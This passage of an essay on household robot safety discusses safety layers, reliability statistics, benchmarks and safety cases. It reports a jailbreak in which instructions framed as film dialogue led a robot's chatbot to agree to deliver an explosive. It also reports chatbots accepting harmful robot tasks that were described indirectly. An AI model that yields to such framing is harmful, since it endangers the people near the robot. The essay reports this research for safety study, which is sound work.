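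Binet's own remedy is to test the robot against recordings that cover the conditions it will work in, using software that behaves identically every time. Copper Robotics makes such software, but the advice is sound because engineers can't investigate a failure they can't reproduce. However, testing against recordings doesn't protect people in situations the recordings don't include, and a braking filter might.

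### What containment depends on

Tsai and colleagues assume that a faulty component cannot bypass the protection, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. The designer of a household robot has to make those assumptions true.

Every command that can move a motor has to pass through the safety layer, including commands from a remote operator, a repair technician's laptop and the routine that parks the robot on its charger. The main controller must also have no way to change the layer's settings. If the layer reads its speed limit from a file that the main controller can edit, a faulty update to the controller could raise the limit from 0.5 to 5 metres per second, and the layer would then enforce the higher limit.

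The layer also has to detect the hazard it guards against. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, so a robot may recognise the glass and grip it properly but still burn the person who takes it. A temperature sensor in the hand would provide a measurement that a simple rule could check, without relying on the main controller's camera.

Finally, a safe fallback has to remain available until the layer acts. In the braking example, a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, one metre from a person, is within its limit with empty hands but over it with a full cup. If it picks up the cup and keeps the empty-handed limit, it may reach a point where it must either hit the person or spill on them. Safeguards can also conflict. Tsai and colleagues observe that an abrupt stop could protect the robot's arm while leaving the lamp cord pulling on the pitcher.

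### The paint on the cloth

A correct rule can fail because the robot loses track of what happened earlier. In a thought experiment by Tsai and colleagues, a household robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and starts to rinse it, but someone interrupts with another task. Later the robot has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the camera can't show whether any paint is left, and the task record may list the cleaning as done. The robot uses the cloth and stains the chair.

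The rule "don't wipe a clean surface with a dirty cloth" was correct from the start. The same lapse could have injured someone if the cloth had had oven cleaner on it and the chair had been a baby's high chair.

Barrier conditions have this weakness because h(x) depends only on the current state. The filter cannot distinguish two cloths that look alike and lie in the same place unless x records what each has touched. The safety layer therefore needs a memory, and someone has to decide what may change it. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping a restriction on an object until the robot has evidence that the restriction no longer applies. Neither starting to rinse the cloth nor a note that reads "cleaned" counts as such evidence. The robot could inspect the unfolded cloth, wash it again or fetch one it knows is clean.

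They also suggest a safe way to test this. The final scene is the same in every run, but the robot has either finished and checked the cleaning, been interrupted, or only recorded the cleaning as complete. Researchers then measure the paint left on the cloth and on a piece of white fabric. Moving the cloth or adding similar ones would show whether the restriction follows the right object. Nobody has run the experiment yet. An existing benchmark has a similar rule about contaminated tools, but its simulator supplies the information about which tools are contaminated, and a robot in a kitchen would have to find that out for itself.

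### Separate safeguards or a safer model?

Developers can train a model to behave safely instead of surrounding it with checks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone can't be enough. Catastrophic accidents are rare in training data, so a model has few examples to learn from. If it then responds to an unfamiliar hazard with an unsafe action, no separate check can stop the command before it reaches the motors.

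One proposed design has two separate gates. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or send the user a question. An action gate checks each movement against physical limits, and its decision is final. Because the gates are separate from the model, engineers can test or replace either gate without retraining the whole system.

Their main household example shows why the gates should share information. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, leaving the robot stopped in the middle of the room, still holding the pan. If the gates share information, the system widens the clearance around the child from 0.3 to 1.0 metres because the pan is hot. The action gate then slows the robot and steers it to a more distant spot where it can put the pan down. This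 is an illustration rather than an experiment, and it depends on the perception system recognising both the child and the heat.

There is some experimental support for adding a safety layer to a finished model. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) reports that adding a safety layer to a general-purpose controller prevented collisions with the surroundings in an air-hockey task, without any safety training for the controller. The test was limited, however, because an air-hockey table's edges are fixed and can be identified without common sense.

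Training has two advantages over a safety layer. A model that has learned not to mix cleaning products may never propose mixing them, so the robot doesn't have to stop halfway through the job. Training can also cover dangers for which nobody has written a rule. But people can word instructions so that a model ignores its training. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a test in which researchers framed their instructions as film dialogue, and a robot's chatbot agreed to deliver an explosive device. The researchers recommend combining explicit written rules, checks at several stages and safety training.

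The two approaches can also interfere with each other. When a filter changes a VLA's movement, the robot may end up in a position unlike any in the model's training recordings, and the model's next commands may be worse. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the model can continue after a correction.

A rough calculation shows why a maker would want both a safety layer and a well-trained controller. If the controller issues ten dangerous commands a day and the safety layer misses one in 1,000, a dangerous command gets through about every 100 days. If better training cuts the dangerous commands to one every ten days, one gets through about every 27 years. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

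Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and the safety layer is valid only if the layer is no more likely to fail when the controller does. Kim and colleagues concede that this is hard to ensure when the layer is a large learned model, since models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data. If neither model has learned to recognise a child under a blanket, the controller will propose stepping on the blanket and the safety layer will approve it. A bumper switch that cuts the drive at the first light touch does not depend on training data, so it avoids this shared failure and is worth fitting even to a robot with an excellent camera.

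## What evidence would show that a robot is safe enough?

Months of harmless operation by a large fleet can show that a household robot seldom injures anyone, but not that it almost never does. A maker therefore also needs tests of rare, dangerous situations, and an argument that the results apply to real homes.

### How many harmless hours?

Suppose a fleet runs for n hours without a harmful failure. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

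e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 10,000 robots work four hours a day, they accumulate 40,000 hours a day.

| Rate to support, per hour | Hours needed without a harmful failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 75 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 750 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | about 205 years |

A single harmful failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which turns 75 days into 119.

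The formula is easy to misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, derive the same multiples and set strict conditions for using them. Every failure must have been detected, the chance of failure must stay constant, and the software must receive the same inputs in the same proportions as it did in the past. There must also be no hidden factors affecting the software. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

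Homes easily violate the condition about inputs. If 5% of the 10,000 robots live with a crawling child, those 500 robots accumulate 2,000 relevant hours a day. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for such homes would take just over four years, compared with 75 days for the whole fleet.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, showed that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years. The paper also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the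 first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

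Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare their rates. In a reply to the RAND report, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the more useful measure, since seat belts and airbags will continue to keep many crashes from being fatal. A robot maker could similarly count spills instead of scalds. If one spill in 100 scalds someone, a limit of one scald per million hours becomes one spill per 10,000 hours. The fleet could support that claim with 30,000 robot-hours without a spill, which would take 18 hours. However, the one-in-100 figure is hard to justify, and it would be much too low for a home with a toddler.

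### When earlier hours still count

If the maker changes the software every week and earlier hours no longer count, the fleet never has more than 280,000 relevant hours. The upper bound on the rate of harmful failures then stays near 10⁻⁵ per hour, however many years the robots have been in use. At that rate, the fleet could have a harmful failure every two or three days.

Discarding every hour recorded before an update is often too strict. If a change-impact analysis shows that an update to towel folding cannot affect how the robot carries tea, the earlier hours of carrying tea should still count. The decision is harder when an update does affect how the robot carries tea and the engineers believe it is an improvement.

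*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how much the old record should count in that case. If an assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old version's record counts in full. If the assessor is 99% confident, a long enough record can still make new testing unnecessary. But in one example with 80% confidence, the new version needed much more testing even though the old one had driven 69 million miles without a death, because those miles are weak evidence about the 20% chance that the new version is worse.

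*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier evidence of safety still counts after conditions change. In its example, an unchanged driverless car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so a robot maker shouldn't use the figure of 120.

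*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an older result that, after a maker fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the past successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count. On that assumption, a fleet with one scald in three million hours would have an upper bound of about 1.6 scalds per million hours, and the maker would need more hours without a scald to lower it.

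The risk from frequent updates also adds up. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sums the risk of each new version to set an upper limit on the risk of the whole series. If each weekly update has at most a 1% chance of causing a dangerous violation, the chance of at least one such violation in a year could be as high as 52%.

### Making rare situations happen on purpose

Most fleet hours are uneventful, so testers can learn faster by staging dangerous situations. If a child runs into the path of a robot carrying hot tea once every 1,000 hours, about 3,000 successful trials in a row would support the claim that the robot scalds a child this way at most once per million hours. At three minutes each, the trials would take 150 robot hours, instead of the three million needed in ordinary use.

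This shortcut requires a reliable estimate of how often children run at the robot, and realistic trials of those encounters. For example, a padded dummy on a rail would be a poor substitute for a toddler who trips and grabs the robot's arm.

Simulation lets testers try far more variations without hurting anyone. Tsai and colleagues propose starting with ordinary chores and real accidents, then changing details such as the temperature of a drink, the friction of the floor or the position of a person. The test program would keep the variants that bring the robot closest to an accident and alter them further. Some tests would begin with the room as an earlier chore left it. The program would also record how bad the outcome was and whether the robot still had a safe way out.

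A search that targets hazards such as slippery floors and running children is good at finding faults, but it can't give a failure rate because it includes many more of these hazards than a family would have at home.

Safety benchmarks, fixed sets of tests that researchers can run on different models, also don't measure how often a robot would injure someone at home. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 simulated scenarios in 13 categories, including excessive force, coming too close to something hot and following contradictory instructions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates its scenarios from adjustable settings and compares eight VLA models. Developers can use these benchmarks to compare how well two models handle a known danger. But a model that passes 99% of the scenarios might cause an injury every day or every ten years, depending on how often situations like the ones it failed occur in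 the home.

Physical tests also have gaps. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-year evaluation of two cleaning robots and a library assistant, first under controlled conditions and later in public use. Safety experts had to adapt industrial procedures because the usual test objects represent healthy working adults. One standard for laser sensors, for instance, uses cylinders and cones covered in material as dark as black corduroy trousers. A sensor that reliably detects an adult's trouser leg could still miss a baby lying on a rug.

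### Four chatbots with an imaginary robot

A household robot also needs to refuse some requests. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would refuse. They told each of four chatbots from December 2023 that it was controlling a robot that had arms and an accurate description of its surroundings. The chatbots then rated a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible.

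Microsoft's Copilot rated one of the harmful tasks acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but accepted it when it was described as photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. This is worrying for household robots because people at home describe what they want done and seldom name the category of harm.

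The test involved only text, with no physical robot, and the safety results come from one run of each prompt. The researchers also counted it as a failure when a chatbot called a harmful task feasible. That is a strict standard, because a chatbot can correctly say that a robot could poison a drink without agreeing to do it.

The journal version came out in 2025, but the chatbots tested are now three years old, and ChatGPT was using GPT-3.5, so the scores can't be used to predict how current models would answer. The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes the researchers' call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. The case for certification doesn't depend on these scores, because a maker has to test the model it ships.

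### Changing one fact at a time

A robot that fails to put a power bank on a hot stove may have recognised the danger, or it may simply have dropped the power bank. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by testing vision-language-action (VLA) models in pairs of nearly identical scenes. The robot has to put the power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. Both tasks need the same movement, so a robot that completes both has the skill to place the power bank but lacks the judgement to keep it off the stove.

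The researchers trained four VLA models further, using only demonstrations of safe tasks, and compared early and final versions on ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks. The final versions completed more of the safe tasks, but also more of the dangerous ones. Training had made the models more skilful at placing objects but hadn't taught them where an object shouldn't go.

*HazardArena* also records how far the robot gets with a dangerous action, so that a clumsy robot isn't mistaken for a cautious one. A robot that carries the power bank to the stove but drops it at the last moment counts as having committed to the action.

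The same weakness appeared when one of the models, π0, was tested on a physical Franka arm with five pairs of tasks. Two remedies also had flaws. A separate vision-language model that checked the robot's actions missed dangers it lacked the knowledge to recognize, and training with examples of refusal made the robot react to superficial features of a scene. These results are more relevant to household robots than the chatbot ratings because the models were controlling movement. They are still limited evidence about a commercial robot with its own protections around the model.

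For the hot-drink errand, Tsai and colleagues suggest asking a robot to hand over the same glass when it is cold, warm and dangerously hot. The robot should hand over the cold glass and do something else with the hot one. Testers need both because a robot that always refuses, or always hands over the glass, could pass a test that used only one of them. Testers should also try a hot glass that gives off no steam, since it can look just like a cold one.

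### A safety case for hot drinks

A maker still has to explain what safety claim all these results support. No evidence can prove that a robot will never scald anyone while carrying hot drinks, so engineers need to turn that claim into a limit, such as fewer than one scald per ten million trips.

They also have to state the context. Here, the robot has a broad wheeled base and works in a flat without stairs, where a toddler may be present. It carries one mug at a time, with the lid closed and at most 300 millilitres of liquid inside. If the family moves to a house with steps between rooms, the argument no longer applies.

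| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lifts a hot drink only if the lid is closed | Paired trials with closed, loose and missing lids | A lid that looks closed but isn't |
| It detects people and animals early enough to stop | Trials with child-sized dummies in different light and postures | A child under a blanket |
| It stops without spilling | Braking tests with different mugs and floors | A loose rug |
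| It keeps its grip and stays upright | Grip tests and tipping calculations | A wet handle |
| It puts the mug where a child can't reach it | Trials with different furniture | A chair beside the counter |
| Updates preserve all of this | Change-impact analysis and repeated tests | An effect that nobody traced |

The argument also has to include the reason each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. Ten thousand successful stops with an adult-sized dummy are good evidence that the robot will stop for adults, but applying the result to a crawling baby would need further justification.

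An example with invented numbers shows how to look for the largest source of risk. Suppose robots in 10,000 homes with toddlers each carry ten hot drinks a day in mugs without lids, and a toddler comes close on one trip in ten. The robot fails to notice one approach in 1,000, and one in ten of these failures scalds the child. It also drops one mug in 100,000, which scalds the child only if the child is close. Across all the homes, unnoticed approaches would cause one scald a day and dropped mugs one every ten days, so a better gripper would prevent few of the scalds.

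If a lid prevents 99 scalds in 100, the total falls to about four a year. But if families forget the lid on one drink in ten, it rises to about 44. The weakest link is then an assumption about the family rather than any part of the robot. The maker could fix it by programming the robot to refuse open mugs, provided the robot can recognise a lid reliably. (The calculation treats the failures as independent. A hard collision could also knock off the lid, so the true figure could be higher.)

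### UL 4600 and the BIG argument

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case but leaves the design and the acceptable level of risk to the maker. It lists many hazards and common mistakes so that engineers address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements during use that show whether the safety case still holds. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that the standard explicitly encourages evidence from operation.

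Those features would suit a household robot well, but its maker would also have to account for hazards that cars don't have, such as a toddler pulling on an arm that is holding a mug.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, from the University of York (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), focuses on how the parts of a safety case fit together. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as privacy. "Integrated" means connecting the technical argument to the people and surroundings it concerns, and "grounded" means building on established safety practice, including hazard analysis.

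It contains four arguments. For the hot-drink robot, they might cover:

- **Ethics:** whether it is fair to put a toddler at risk so that an adult can have tea brought to the sofa, and whether better detection justifies more cameras in the home.
- **The whole system:** how the lid, the brakes, the sensors and the family's habits together prevent a scald.
- **A model with one purpose:** whether the person detector's training and test images include enough children in enough postures.
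- **A general-purpose model:** what the model that plans chores might do with an unusual request, and which safeguards limit it.

Habli and colleagues say that a general-purpose model needs a safety argument for its use in a particular system, as well as one about its general abilities. This is sensible for a robot, because a language model that refuses to explain how to burn someone may still choose a route that takes hot tea past a baby.

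### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who develops hazard analysis methods, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a robot is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence.

In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. That assumption led them to stop looking for danger, and they left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

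An independent assessor could challenge the safety argument, but the Nimrod case shows that appointing one is not enough. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without checking it properly. For a household robot, the assessor would need the raw test data, time to run further tests, and a fee that does not depend on approval. The assessor could start from the claim that the robot will scald someone and try to demonstrate it. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to encourage this attitude. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's defence ministry later rejected the approach.

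Feakins and colleagues' second reply is that engineers should begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the product is retired. They use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely approves a finished design. If engineers draft the safety case early, they could realize that the robot's hand needs a temperature sensor while there is still time to add one, instead of having to justify its absence the week before launch.

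Both replies are reasonable, but little firm evidence supports either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because the idea seems sound, not because studies have shown that they prevent accidents. Accepting a safety case in place of tests would be unwise. A safety case is useful mainly because it exposes assumptions that an outsider can check, such as that families always use lids.

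### How safe is enough?

Zero injuries is a good aim, but it is useless as a test of whether a robot is safe enough. However long a fleet runs without an injury, the upper bound on its injury rate, 3/n, stays above zero. People also already accept some risk from ordinary household products, such as kettles that can scald them.

A more realistic standard is that a robot should injure people no more often than a human helper or a comparable appliance does. Applying this standard requires injury figures for the same task in similar homes. A parent who carries tea past a toddler twice a day may spill it more often per trip than a robot would, but a robot that makes ten trips a day could still cause more scalds in total. Precise comparisons would also come too late, because estimating an accident rate to within 20% takes about 96 accidents by the formula that Kalra and Paddock use, and it would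 be wrong to wait for that many children to be scalded.

British safety law requires makers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk further unless the cost, trouble or time would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a $10 sensor could stop each robot in the invented fleet above from ever lifting an open mug. Fitting all 10,000 robots would cost $100,000 and prevent about 40 scalds in the first year, or one for every $2,500. A maker would struggle to argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate.

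Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers need to estimate how reliable software is to apply this principle, and that they can do so in some cases but not all. Where they can, a maker that merely follows a standard may miss a worthwhile improvement. But a figure like 40 scalds is only as accurate as the guesses behind it, and Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

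Some researchers would also count future benefits. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the possibility of accepting a small risk from driverless cars now in return for larger safety gains later. This reasoning is stronger for cars than for robots that fetch tea. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so delaying safer cars could lead to many deaths, whereas delaying a tea-fetching robot would mostly cause inconvenience. The argument might be stronger for a robot that prevents falls among frail people.

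The most defensible standard requires the maker to take every reasonable precaution and to keep the remaining risk below a limit that the maker does not set alone. For children, who get little of the benefit and can't consent, that limit should be well below the risk that adults accept for themselves.

### What reports from homes would add

A useful log of robots' work in homes would include the hours each robot spent near people, the number of hot drinks it carried, its near misses, each time a person intervened, and the software version. These records would replace the invented figures in the calculations above, such as how often a toddler comes close, with real data.

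Records from homes are never complete. If families report only half of the scalds, the upper bound on the scald rate doubles, and the fleet needs 150 days instead of 75 to support a bound of one per million hours. Reports can also be vague. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under every possible interpretation and claiming only the lowest. If a robot spilled two drinks and nobody noted whether they were hot, the maker should calculate the result for zero, one and two hot drinks, and use the least favourable.

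Makers would need to agree on definitions, because one company might record a near miss where another records a normal stop. They would also have to send the data to a body that can compare companies, such as a regulator. That body could link three odd accidents with three different brands to a shared fault, perhaps in a person detector that all three makers bought from the same supplier. To protect families' privacy, the log could record that a child came within a metre of the robot, but not keep the video.

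The maker should also act on the log. If the safety case assumes that a toddler comes close once a day and the log shows ten times a day, the expected number of scalds rises about tenfold. The maker should then stop the robots from carrying hot drinks in homes with toddlers until it has corrected the argument or improved the robot.
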